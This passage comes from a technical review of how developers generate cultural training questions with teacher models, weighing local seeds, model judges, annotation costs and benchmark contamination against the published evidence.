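Chen and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, but a teacher model also has to generate them. A model might recognise a dish when asked about it but never mention it unprompted. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined the foods a model named for different cultures and checked which of them the model had memorised as belonging to the culture. Such foods appeared in 42.2% of the responses for Mexico and in none for Trinidad. Of the 2,370 foods in the responses, 98 appeared for more than half of the cultures. A teacher with no culture-specific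 dish to name can use one of these instead, and the resulting question would pass most filters.

### Little culture in later training data

Even knowledge that a model picks up from the web may get little use afterwards. Sahu and colleagues call this the "culture funnel". They had a language model label whether the content of 5.6 million texts and prompts was cultural. These came from ten datasets, some for training and some for testing. Four of the training sets represent successive stages of training.

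| Stage | Dataset | What the model labelled | Cultural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX, a sample of web pages | Whole texts | 65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | Prompts only | 12 |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | Prompts only | 18 |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | Prompts only | 0.8 |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, but UltraFeedback has a larger share than Dolci. The decline is steadier within some subjects, such as the humanities and arts, where the share falls from 88% to 49%, then 36%, then 26%, though the last figure is based on only 73 prompts. The overall drop comes largely from the choice of subjects, since maths makes up about 42% of the labelled prompts in Dolci and 89% of those in OpenThoughts.

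The comparison between the first row and the others is rough. A web page of several thousand words has many more chances to mention a holiday or a local dish than a two-line prompt. The web sample also included 100,000 English texts and up to 10,000 from each other language, so its mix of languages isn't what a model would see in training. The label is also broad. It covers adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees and nearly 95% of translation requests, and human annotators often disagreed about what to count. These problems could not turn 0.8% into a large share, but they may explain part of the fall from 65% to 12%.

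A fairer comparison is with ShareLM, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots and chose to share. There too, the model labelled only the users' side, and about 24% of it was cultural. Culture came up about twice as often among real users as in Dolci's prompts, even though the researchers left Dolci's coding prompts out of the count.

These counts cover what goes into training, but Sahu and colleagues don't know how much cultural knowledge a model forgets during training. They also had no access to the training data of commercial teachers such as GPT or Gemini. Their training tests give more direct evidence of whether the later stages matter.

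For the first test, they translated 50,000 of Dolci's English prompts into 66 languages and kept only the examples labelled cultural, about 475,000. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, on these examples. For the second, they trained the base version of the model on the full 3.1 million examples, with and without markers, which were short labels on the prompts and answers giving the subject, task, country and kind of culture involved.

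| Test | Change from fine-tuning on the cultural part | Change from adding markers |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Maths | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global-MMLU (exams) | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |

The first column suggests that filtering existing data may do little to correct the drift towards the familiar. The prompts were translated from English, so they probably contained few facts that the model lacked. The paper concludes that writing or collecting cultural material may work better than selecting it from existing data.

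The markers added no new questions or customs, so the gain on NormAd seems to come from better use of knowledge the model already had. The slightly lower BLEnD score is consistent with this. But the gain depends heavily on the prompt, holding when the model answers multilingual prompts directly and shrinking to 2.8 points with English prompts. When the model reasons step by step before answering, the version with markers scores almost 4 points lower with both kinds of prompt. Each result comes from a single training run.

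### One answer for a divided culture

A training pair normally has one answer, but the people it is meant to describe may disagree. Suppose that 60% of a town thinks guests should take off their shoes and 40% thinks they needn't. A model that always gives the majority answer matches a randomly chosen resident 60% of the time. If it gave each answer as often as residents do, it would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Anyone who picks models by accuracy will therefore pick the one that never gives the minority's answer.

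The loss function doesn't force this. If the training data contained both answers in the right proportions, the student would get the lowest loss by assigning them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But if the teacher gives only its most likely answer to each question, the training data leaves out the answer that should appear 40% of the time.

In the survey study described earlier, Ziaei measured this kind of loss by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers to a question for one country by the standard deviation of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do. Ziaei followed the ratio through the public training stages of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B.

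| Stage | Exact matches (%) | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The first stage after pretraining removed about half of the overall spread and raised accuracy by less than a point. It also opened a gap between the Western countries and the rest that the base model didn't have. Fine-tuning on real survey answers improved accuracy but widened the gap slightly. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, so 57.9% is a modest result.

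On one survey item, people rate how justified a man is in beating his wife, from 1 ("never") to 10. The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The Kenyans surveyed averaged 3.44, and their answers varied widely. Most developers would want a chatbot to answer "never" when a user asks for its own view, but a teacher model that describes Kenyan opinion as unanimous is inaccurate.

Some loss of spread is unavoidable because the model is given only a short profile of each person, and people with the same profile disagree. Ziaei estimated that the best possible single guess from these profiles would keep about 0.31 of the spread. The Western countries stayed well above that level, but Nigeria was far below it at 0.11, so the model missed differences among Nigerians that it could have predicted from the profiles. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers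 and moved the overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

The study used only six test questions, all in English, and some of the base model's extra spread was probably noise. Models from the Qwen family showed little or no gap between the two groups of countries. The results also conflict with the work that attributes lost variety to preference training, since here supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss and preference training restored a little. One line of work measures the variety of answers to a single prompt and the other measures variety across many people, and the stage that reduces variety may differ from model to model.

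### When one model's output trains the next

Small losses can add up over generations, because a student model can later become a teacher and generated text also ends up on web pages that the next generation of models trains on. If each generation learns its teacher's shares exactly and samples at a mild temperature of 0.8, the rarest of the four dishes falls from 5% to about 0.07% in five generations. Sampling once at 0.3 has a similar effect, because the temperatures multiply and 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33.

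Rare customs can disappear even at a temperature of 1. If a custom appears in 0.1% of a model's questions on average, about 37% of sets of 1,000 questions won't include it. If each new model learns only from the previous model's set, a custom that drops out can't return, and the chance that it has disappeared after five generations is about 73%.

Ilia Shumailov and others drew wide attention to this process in 2024 by training models on the output of earlier ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls it by its usual name, model collapse, and describes it as the removal of the tails of a distribution. Most of the less common cultural practices would be in those tails.

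In a reply from the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and others objected that such experiments replace the human data at each step. When they kept the human data and added the generated data to it, the models didn't collapse. In the dish example, keeping the human data would stop the rarest dish from disappearing. If a tenth of every training set is the original human-written questions, and 5% of those are about the rarest dish, then at least five questions in every 1,000 are about that dish, however many generations have passed.

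This is a good answer to the fear that models in general will degrade, and models have in fact kept improving, but it is less reassuring for a small culture. Human-written questions help preserve only the knowledge they contain, so a million of them about cooking and computers won't preserve a custom that none of them mentions. Most cultural projects also involve only one step, from a commercial teacher model to a small student model, so the teacher's own skew is a more immediate problem for them than collapse.

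### Would a stronger teacher solve the problem?

Results from Chen and colleagues give some support to the idea that these problems will pass as teacher models learn more. GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% of their questions correctly, GPT-5.4 50.1% and GPT-5.5 55.1%. DeepSeek's models rose from 39.0% in version 3.2 to 50.4% in version 4. Claude Opus, though, fell from 48.1% in version 4.6 to 39.5% in version 4.7, mainly because the newer model declined to answer more than twice as often. When it answered, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for version 4.6. That makes it a better teacher in one respect, since a missing question does less harm than a wrong answer.

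Better teachers will therefore make fewer factual errors and know more customs, but the gains may be uneven. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that improvements from larger models and more data tend to concentrate on frequent facts, while models retain rare ones less reliably. When Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on the questions they generated from library categories, cultural competence depended on training data and other factors as well as size. Web search doesn't fully make up for this either. It added four or five points to GPT-5.2's score on the questions from Chen and colleagues, and nothing to DeepSeek V3.2's.

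Training a teacher model on more facts also doesn't change how it selects from what it has learned. Suppose a stronger teacher learns a fifth dish and gives it a share of 1%. At a temperature of 0.3, that dish would appear in about two questions in a million. The model that kept naming *To Kill a Mockingbird* in *MAKIEval* had surely been trained on text that mentioned other American novels.

A developer can get less familiar questions from a teacher model by showing it the questions it has already written. *Dynamic Context Evolution* reports that this worked in combination with other measures, but that no single measure was enough. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, models told to avoid their earlier stories still wrote new ones that were much alike. Where the method works, a more knowledgeable teacher helps because it has more to ask about after the familiar questions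 are used up.

Disagreement within a culture is a similar case. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how a group's answers would be distributed, then sampled from that distribution. On the question about wife-beating, the spread of answers rose from zero to about the human level, so the model had some information about disagreement that its earlier answers didn't show. The method lowered overall accuracy by 12 points and made the answers too varied on questions where people mostly agree. Newer models don't clearly do better without this method. GPT-5.4-mini's answers had 0.65 of the human spread and GPT-4o's had 0.58, a difference well within the margin of error.

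The drift towards the familiar depends on what developers choose to train on. Labs have improved recent models partly by training them on maths, code and reasoning, and if their data resemble OpenThoughts, they include almost nothing about culture. A lab could add cultural material, but a higher maths score doesn't show that it has.

A teacher model trained on text can't learn what exists only in speech and habit. A future model may well learn from a Romanian web page that women in Iași give the charms to men on 1 March. But if a nearby village does it differently and nobody has recorded this, the model can't generate a question about it until someone there writes it down or tells a researcher.

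## Grounding the questions in local sources and local people

Developers can take the subject matter of their questions from local texts or local people and leave only the wording to the teacher model.

Projects differ in how strictly they ground their questions in local sources. Rotaru took subjects from Romanian web addresses, which contain no facts, so the teacher model had to supply the facts. Liashkov and colleagues gave their teacher model excerpts from Tajik textbooks, which contain both subjects and facts.

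Even a small addition by the teacher can cause many errors. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,847 questions that Indonesians had helped to develop, each about a custom particular to one province. In one, a woman buys traditional cloth for her daughter-in-law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the customs but replaced the name of each province with a clue, which it had to find itself. North Sumatra, for example, became the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies. The researchers checked 3,000 of the new questions and found serious faults in 26% of them, such as false statements or a clue that gave away the answer. The figure was 68% when the clue was a comparison between provinces, such as which has the third-largest area of rice fields.

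### Finding seeds in Wikipedia

The *C-Mining* project, by researchers mostly at Huawei, looks for cultural seeds without asking a person or a language model what counts as cultural. It uses a multilingual embedding model, which usually places an English article about apples close to Chinese and German articles about apples. The researchers expected articles about things specific to one culture to lie close to each other and far from articles in other languages. One example is *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a social and moral order in ancient China.

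They used three million entries from the English Wikipedia and one million each from the Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish ones. The process had six steps:

1. A program removed entries about dates, numbers, measurements and the like.
2. It made an embedding of each remaining entry's title and first paragraph, and grouped similar entries within each language.
3. In each group, it kept the entries that were closer than the median to their five nearest neighbours. Among these, it favoured articles whose paragraphs were closely related to each other.
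4. It put the remaining entries from all six languages together and grouped them again.
5. It kept a group if it had at least five entries and more than 80% of them were in one language.
6. Qwen3-235B received the most central entries of each group and wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions with answers, 50,000 pairs in all.

A group with nine Chinese entries and one English entry passes the fifth step because 9/10 is more than 0.8. A group of 12 entries about apples, two in each language, fails because each language's share is only 2/12.

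Some of these steps make long-tail topics less likely to be selected. An article about a little-known custom may have few similar articles, so it can fail the third or fifth step. The score for related paragraphs also favours long articles, because it is an entropy and can't exceed log n for an article with n paragraphs. That limit is about 1.1 for three paragraphs and 2.3 for ten. The published formula doesn't correct for this.

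The 80% rule also removes customs shared by speakers of several of the six languages. Christmas markets, for example, might have articles in German, French and English. Because the rule works by language, a Spanish-language group can mix customs from Spain, Mexico and Peru.

Professional linguists scored each seed from 0 to 4 for how specific it was to a culture, without knowing which method had produced it. In all six languages, the mined seeds scored higher on average than those from CultureAtlas, an earlier collection. The scoring guide included criteria such as whether an outsider would need an explanation, but none for whether people in the culture care about the subject.

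The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on the 50,000 pairs and tested them on four cultural benchmarks.

| Model and training | CulturalBench-Hard (%) | CultureScope (%) | SAGE (%) | BLEnD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 34.75 | 80.64 | 93.19 | 77.12 |
| 7B, mined seeds | 40.78 | 82.65 | 96.59 | 80.94 |
| 32B, before | 44.62 | 82.07 | 95.01 | 82.63 |
| 32B, random seeds | 43.31 | 83.22 | 96.84 | 81.13 |
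| 32B, seeds from steps 1 to 3 only | 44.83 | 83.39 | 95.16 | 83.38 |
| 32B, mined seeds | 46.98 | 84.38 | 97.57 | 85.81 |

The paper's text gives the smaller model's gain on BLEnD as 3.13 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.82.

The random seeds help separate the effect of the seeds from that of practice. The researchers drew them from Wikipedia and had questions written from them in the same way. The 32B model did worse on CulturalBench-Hard and BLEnD after training on these questions than before, so practice alone can't explain the gain on those two tests.

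The seeds mattered less on the other two tests. Random seeds produced 1.83 of the 2.56 points gained on SAGE and half of the gain on CultureScope. The researchers ran this control only on the larger model, although the smaller one had the biggest gain. They also chose the 80% threshold because models trained with it scored highest, which may inflate the results a little. Such differences might also be due to chance.

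Encyclopedia articles may not be the best source of seeds, either. A 7B model trained on CultureBank, the collection drawn from Reddit and TikTok, scored within a point of the one trained on the mined seeds on three of the four tests, and about three points lower on BLEnD.

### Writing questions from articles about India

For the cultural part of UPDESH, Chitale and colleagues relied on the categories of Wikipedia's editors to decide what was cultural. They started from "Culture of India" and a similar category for the states and territories, followed the subcategories two or three levels down, and collected about 26,800 articles on festivals, food, arts, architecture and religious practices. Qwen3-235B then wrote questions that required combining information from different parts of an article, and answered them in a separate step.

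Before filtering, this part had 375,700 examples in 14 languages, or about 26,800 per language. Each article therefore seems to have produced one question in each language. If so, the set covers only about 26,800 cultural subjects, and an article about a Punjabi festival would also have produced a question in Tamil.

Native speakers rarely gave UPDESH's examples the lowest score, but this is only weak evidence that the training data helps users. To test that, the team collected practical questions from people in India and had seven versions of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, answer them. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each of 91,982 comparisons. The team converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

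| Phi-4 trained on | Elo rating | Comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UPDESH, shorter maximum text length | 1,696 | 71.1 |
| IndicAlign | 1,659 | 66.9 |
| UPDESH, standard version | 1,607 | 61.8 |
| UPDESH, translated reasoning problems only | 1,537 | 46.4 |
| UPDESH, Wikipedia-based part only | 1,483 | 52.1 |
| Bactrian-X | 1,311 | 26.2 |
| Aya Collection | 1,208 | 8.8 |

A lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the top version, which leads IndicAlign by 37 points, should beat it about 55% of the time. The two full UPDESH versions were trained on the same data and differed only in the maximum text length during training, yet they are 89 points apart. That is more than the gap between either of them and IndicAlign, so the ranking can't show which of the two datasets is better. It also doesn't compare grounded data with ungrounded data, because IndicAlign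 includes conversations generated from Indian Wikipedia articles, alongside translated and crowdsourced material.

The two halves of UPDESH are hard to compare. The model trained on the Wikipedia-based half won more comparisons than the one trained on translated reasoning problems, but it has a lower Elo rating. The team updated the ratings after each comparison, so the order may have affected them. Bactrian-X, which consists of translated English instructions, did far worse than any version of UPDESH. This is consistent with a benefit from local material, but the datasets also differ in size, tasks and teacher models.

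Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may not document many customs of under-represented Indian communities, and that their dataset may therefore favour well-documented urban practices over those of rural areas and minorities. Searching Wikipedia better can't fix this. CultureSynth, the question set that started from library categories, has the same weakness to the extent that it relies on Wikipedia.

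Some of the missing cultural knowledge exists in other forms. *TharuChat* (2026), a project on the Tharu language of southern Nepal, digitised children's stories and oral folk tales and showed them to the teacher model as examples of how people speak. The teacher model then wrote questions and answers about festivals, food, citizenship papers and the land registry. It often used Tharu words with Hindi grammar and sometimes mixed two dialects in one sentence, so the developers had to filter its output. The stories may have improved its vocabulary, but folk tales don't explain how to register land, so such facts had to come from the teacher model itself.

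### Asking local people for seeds

A seed is one of the smallest contributions a developer can ask of a local person. In the Indonesian and Sundanese study, one person listed all 750 concepts. Putri and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo could write questions with some basic local knowledge when given such a list, and they recommend combining people and models where money is short. But a general seed such as "crackers" left the model to supply the local detail. The seed "*Kerupuk rambak*, a cracker made of animal skin" would have provided both a local subject and the necessary fact.

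*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a dataset of such names collected in three ways. A program first took dishes, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other items for 29 countries from Wikidata, an open database. Gemini 1.5 Pro then added up to 300 items for each country and subject, in ten rounds of 30, with instructions to avoid everything already on the list. Finally, the team asked people in nine countries, including Brazil, Ghana and Indonesia, to name foods, clothing and holidays.

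These people added about 200 items per subject that the other two methods had missed. This is good evidence that locals can supply seeds that a model doesn't produce, even when told not to repeat itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro is from 2024, and a current model would probably find some of the 200. SCALE contains only names, such as "lavash" for Armenian cuisine, so a teacher that used them as seeds would need to have already learned what they are. Nobody has tested whether training a student on questions made from the locals' items helps.

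The team couldn't check everything Gemini listed, so it ranked the items by how often they came up in web searches and had three native annotators check each item in the least popular 30%. An item stayed in if at least one annotator recognised it as part of the culture. The team chose this lenient rule to keep customs known only in some regions. It acknowledges that the other 70%, which nobody checked, may also contain errors.

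### Writing questions with a model as the opponent

People can also write the questions and test them on a model. Chiu and colleagues built CulturalBench this way. A contributor provided a situation, such as people in Singapore reserving seats with packets of tissues, and an AI helper turned it into a question with four options. The contributor then tried the question on another model and kept revising it to make it harder.

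The team collected more than 3,600 questions and removed those that weren't about a particular region, which left just over 3,000. Five people from the region then answered each question. They had to have the right nationality and to have lived mainly in the region before turning 18. They could choose several options, or reply that none was correct or that they didn't know. The team kept only the 1,696 questions for which at least four of the five agreed on an answer.

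The team didn't give contributors a list of topics, and the topics they chose differed by country. In the final set, 39% of the Italian questions (only 14) are about food, and 24% of the Israeli questions (only 10) are about religion.

The earlier workshops for *CulturalTeaming* tested how much the AI helper contributes. One group had a model to draft questions and suggest revisions, while the other had only the opponent. Drafting a question took 162 seconds with the helper and 183 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions helped people make their questions harder after several revisions, when they had probably run out of ideas. Although the opponent was GPT-3.5, repeated revision in the group without a helper also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 61% to 50%.

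Such questions could make good training data, because they concentrate on things a model gets wrong. But the advice to contributors included tricks such as negating a question, which makes it harder without requiring any more cultural knowledge. A developer would have to discourage these tricks and choose an opponent similar to the student.

CulturalBench keeps a question only if four of five annotators agree on it. This rule suits a test, where one wrong answer in the key affects every model's score, but it makes questions about regional customs less likely to pass when the annotators come from all over a country.

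| Share of people who would approve the item | Passes if 1 of 3 approves (%) | Passes if 4 of 5 approve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (a national custom) | 99.9 | 91.9 |
| 20% (a regional custom) | 48.8 | 0.7 |
| 5% (an error that a few people miss) | 14.3 | 0.003 |

The lenient rule keeps about half of the regional customs and one in seven errors, while the strict rule removes nearly all of both.

Chiu and colleagues had this problem with questions about Wales, which people elsewhere in Britain couldn't answer. They had people living in Wales check these questions again. The recruitment platform could select people by region in Britain and the United States, but not in most other countries. A question about who gives the mărțișor in Iași would probably fail the check if the five annotators came from all over Romania. Developers can avoid this by recording where each seed comes from and having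 someone from that region check the question.

### When a model does the checking

Permadi and colleagues had 22,164 questions, too many to check by hand, so they used three model judges and kept a question if at least two accepted it. They compared the automatic ratings with native speakers' verdicts on a sample. Of the sampled questions that passed, 78% were acceptable to native speakers (the precision), and 82% of all acceptable questions in the sample passed (the recall).

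The filter improves the set, but even with those figures, more than one in five of the questions it keeps are bad. In the team's first manual check, about 65% of the questions were acceptable. At that rate, the filter would keep 533 of the 650 acceptable questions in a set of 1,000, and about 150 of the 350 bad ones. The native speakers agreed with each other only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect), so part of the disagreement is over what counts as a good question.

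Chitale and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of native speakers and found 96 to 98% agreement on toxicity, but only 45 to 60% on subtler qualities such as fluency and whether a character in a dialogue stays consistent. Even the high figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o can judge toxicity, because people flagged only one of 500 samples as problematic, and a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them almost every time. GPT-4o also chose the winners in the comparison of answers to Indian users' questions, which is another reason to treat that ranking with caution.

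Newer models used as judges still miss many cultural errors. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 long answers and stories written by models. One story set in Indonesia describes a city as smelling pleasantly of jasmine, a scent that Indonesians associate with funerals and ceremonies. No model found more than 48% of the marked errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.51, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. Judges did better when the prompt described the subtler kinds of error and gave examples, which developers can easily copy.

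Model judges seem to do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), they agreed with people on whether an answer to a riddle was right about as well as people agreed with each other. But each judge rejected 25 to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a vote among several models removes fewer errors than it would if they erred independently.

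A model that judges language well may still judge other qualities badly. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks for 1,238 answers with a human annotator's. Agreement was 0.83 on language quality but about 0.1 on two of the other three criteria, where the model's average marks were roughly ten times the human's. Developers can therefore let a model judge grammar in some languages, but they need local people to judge whether a question is apt and its answer is right.

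### What people and programs cost

Published costs cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| Source | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Putri and colleagues | Writing and correcting a question, with answers from five other people | About $1 per question |
| Chitale and colleagues | A native speaker's rating of a generated example | $2 per example |
| *C-Mining*, estimate | Finding seeds among a million entries with its own method | $11.20 |
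| *C-Mining*, estimate | The same with GPT-4o | $1,750 |
| *C-Mining*, estimate | The same with people | Over $50,000 |

It is odd that a rating should cost more than a finished question, but the $2 was unusually generous pay for such work.

The last figure in the table is too high for the cost of human seeds, because it assumes that people are paid five cents to look at each of a million entries. A local person can name some customs without reading an encyclopedia. But the $11.20 covers only the search for seeds, not the writing of 50,000 questions.

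Pay also varies a lot between countries. *CuBEs* (2026), a study of model judges, lists the usual hourly rates on a crowdsourcing platform as $5 in India, $6 in the Philippines, $7 in Nigeria, $13 in the United States and $15 in Germany.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a team in the Philippines has $5,000 to pay local people and can cover the computing separately. At $6 an hour, that buys about 833 hours. The plan below assumes that a person needs two minutes to write a seed with a sentence of fact, and three to check a generated question and its answer. It allows 20 minutes for each test question, with about 11 for writing it, at the pace of the *CulturalTeaming* workshops, and the rest for corrections and for five other people to answer it.

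| Work | Number | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 5,000 | 167 | $1,000 |
| Checks of generated questions and answers | 10,000 | 500 | $3,000 |
| Human-written test questions | 500 | 167 | $1,000 |

The teacher writes two questions from each seed, which makes 10,000 training pairs. A person checks every pair. The same plan would cost about $12,500 at German rates.

The case for human-written questions is strongest for the test set. Models tend to score higher on generated questions than on human-written ones, so a team that tests its student model only on generated questions may think it has succeeded when it hasn't. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a much smaller test would detect only large improvements. The team has to keep the test questions out of the training set.

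Good evidence also supports spending money on seeds. Random seeds made a model worse on two tests where mined seeds made it better, and people in nine countries came up with items that Wikidata and Gemini had missed. But the first result is about seeds from Wikipedia and the second involved no training, so neither shows how much a student model gains from seeds that people write.

Checking takes the largest share because errors are common. Suppose 26% of the generated pairs have serious faults, as in the Indonesian questions with added clues, and a checker finds and corrects 80% of these. Of 10,000 pairs, 2,600 would be faulty before checking and 520 (about 5%) afterward. Generating is cheap, so the team could have the teacher write eight questions per seed instead, but it could still check only 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 pairs, and about 21% of the set would be faulty.

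The smaller, cleaner set might not train a better student. Das and colleagues found that a student did worse when they corrupted half the answers in its training data, but they didn't test whether cleaner data makes up for having only a quarter as much. A team could find out by training one student on each set and comparing the two students on the 500 test questions.

The team could also spend the whole budget on human-written questions. At 20 minutes each, it would get 2,500 questions, or about 4,500 if it skipped the corrections and the five extra answers. For general chat, students learned more from human-written questions than from the same number of generated ones, but nobody has compared 4,500 human-written cultural questions with 10,000 generated from human seeds.

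The right split also depends on how well documented the culture is. For Japan, a program can find plenty of seeds in Wikipedia, so most of the $1,000 for seeds could go to checking. For the Tharu, a program has much less material to search, so the team might need to double the spending on seeds and accept a smaller training set. Where the contributors live matters too. If all 5,000 Philippine seeds came from people in Manila, the training set would contain few customs from villages on other islands, however carefully someone checked it.

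## What a higher benchmark score shows

After training its student model, the Philippine team will want to know whether the model has learned anything about the Philippines. Suppose it answered 45% of the 500 test questions correctly before training and 53% afterwards. New local facts, practice with the format, hints in the answer options and chance can all produce a rise like this, but the team can tell them apart with fairly little work.

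### Practice in the test's own form

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* describes a method that deliberately gives the training data the same format as the test. GPT-4o read a few unlabelled examples of a task, wrote web searches, and turned the results into training examples in that format. For the true-or-false judgements of CulturalBench-Hard, each training example had a question, an answer and a label. In one example, the question is how important rules are in German companies, the answer is that employees follow them strictly, and the label is "True".

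This makes sense for a company that needs a model for one job, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic, because the model will keep getting inputs of that kind. But it makes the scores harder to interpret as measures of knowledge. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen 2.5 7B on the questions about five countries.

| Country | Before training | Trained on survey questions | Trained in the test's form | Always answering "true" |
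|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36.1 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 41.6 |
| Germany | 30.3 | 59.2 | 62.9 | 42.9 |
| South Korea | 38.3 | 47.7 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| Spain | 58.3 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 40.8 |
| Turkey | 47.8 | 45.8 | 56.6 | 40.0 |

The last column gives the F1 score of a model that always answers "true", calculated from the numbers of true and false statements. The calculation assumes that F1 measures how well a model finds the true statements, which fits the published scores. Of the 128 statements about Germany, 35 are true. A model that always answers "true" finds all 35 and wrongly accepts the other 93, so its F1 score is 2 × 35 / (2 × 35 + 93), or 42.9%. The untrained model scored below the last column for China, Germany and South Korea. On the statements about Germany, it could have gained more than 12 points by answering "true" every time. The trained model scored well above the last column for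 every country, so a tendency to answer "true" can't account for the whole gain.

The survey questions, which the team reworded by the CultureLLM method, offer a fairer comparison because there were about as many per culture as there were examples in the test's form. Training on the examples in the test's form gave scores roughly 1 to 13 points higher. However, the two sets differed in content as well as form. The survey questions were about values and had answers from 1 to 4, while the other examples drew on web pages about customs and gave practice in judging statements.

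On a second group of tests, the team dropped the searches about the task and kept only those about the culture in general. Results were about as good in every language except Spanish. The training examples still had the same format as the test, so the format may have mattered more than which facts they contained.

*Task Contamination* (2023) examined two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, both trained from Meta's LLaMA model. They did better than LLaMA on tasks that appeared more than once in their training data.

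One check, known as "train-before-test", is to give both models the same practice before comparing them. A cultural project could train the original model and the student on the same few hundred true-or-false questions about a subject such as geology. If most of the gap between them disappears, the student's advantage came mostly from practice with the format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses this approach and warns that different training sets can change a comparison substantially. It proposes a version based on reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

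### Overlap between training and test

*Mind the Gap* also checked that no training example was an exact copy of a test question. It used SHA-1, which turns any text into a 160-bit code. Changing one letter produces an unrelated code, so the check can't detect a reworded question. For example, it would not match "Do guests in Korea take off their shoes indoors?" with "Should visitors to a Korean home remove their shoes?", although they mean the same thing.

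*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a project on agents that work through a computer's command line, describes a more thorough check. The team compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by looking for shared stretches of text, retrieving near-duplicates and assessing whether their meaning overlapped. With about five million possible pairs, a small team would want to assess meaning only for the pairs that the first two steps find. For cultural questions, someone who knows the place could make that assessment.

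*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes practising a related skill from leakage, which is seeing the test's own questions. It cites the rule used for Tulu 3, which excludes a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of the developers' tests. Developers can also remove just the matching examples, which makes more sense for a small cultural dataset.

Learning is harder to distinguish from leakage when the questions are about cultural facts. If the training set and the test both ask about reserving seats with packets of tissues in Singapore, the student has learned a real fact about Singapore. But a test of a few hundred questions is meant to estimate how well the student knows thousands of other customs too. If training happened to cover the tested customs, the score will overstate how well the student knows the rest. A team could report separate scores for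 test questions that have a close match in the training data and for those that don't. The score on unmatched questions better indicates how the student will do when users ask about customs that training didn't cover.

Test questions can also leak into the training set through the teacher. If a benchmark was online before the teacher's training ended, the teacher may have learned some of its questions and may write close variants of them, even if no one showed it the test. Comparing the finished training set with the test would catch many of these variants.

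### A test written by the teacher

Suppose a teacher model has wrongly learned that men give the mărțișor everywhere in Romania, including Moldavia, where the custom is different. It repeats this mistake in the training pairs, and later in the answer to a test question about an office in Iași, a Moldavian city. The student model is then marked correct for repeating the mistake, while a model that had learned the Moldavian custom would be marked wrong.

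In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much models benefit from taking tests they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote a maths test and a test of general language understanding. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio between the model's own test and a human-written one. On average, the ratio was 0.10 higher on the model's own maths test and 0.06 higher on its own language test.

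They also estimated where this advantage came from.

| Source of the advantage | Share in maths (%) | Share in language understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67 | 80 |
| Choice of subjects | 18 | 11 |
| Wording | 15 | 9 |

One experiment measured the effect of wrong answers by keeping human-written questions and having each model supply the answer key. The estimate for the choice of subjects is less certain because an OpenAI model replaced the human annotators. The results suggest that having people correct the answer key would remove most of the problem, at least for tests like these, but it wouldn't help with customs missing from the teacher model's questions.

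In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, translated one another's texts into English and graded the results. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked its own translations first. Claude placed itself 0.55 of a rank higher than the other two models placed it. When the models wrote the texts but an independent program graded the translations, Claude's advantage fell to 0.09 of a rank. Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept more of theirs (0.12 and 0.24).

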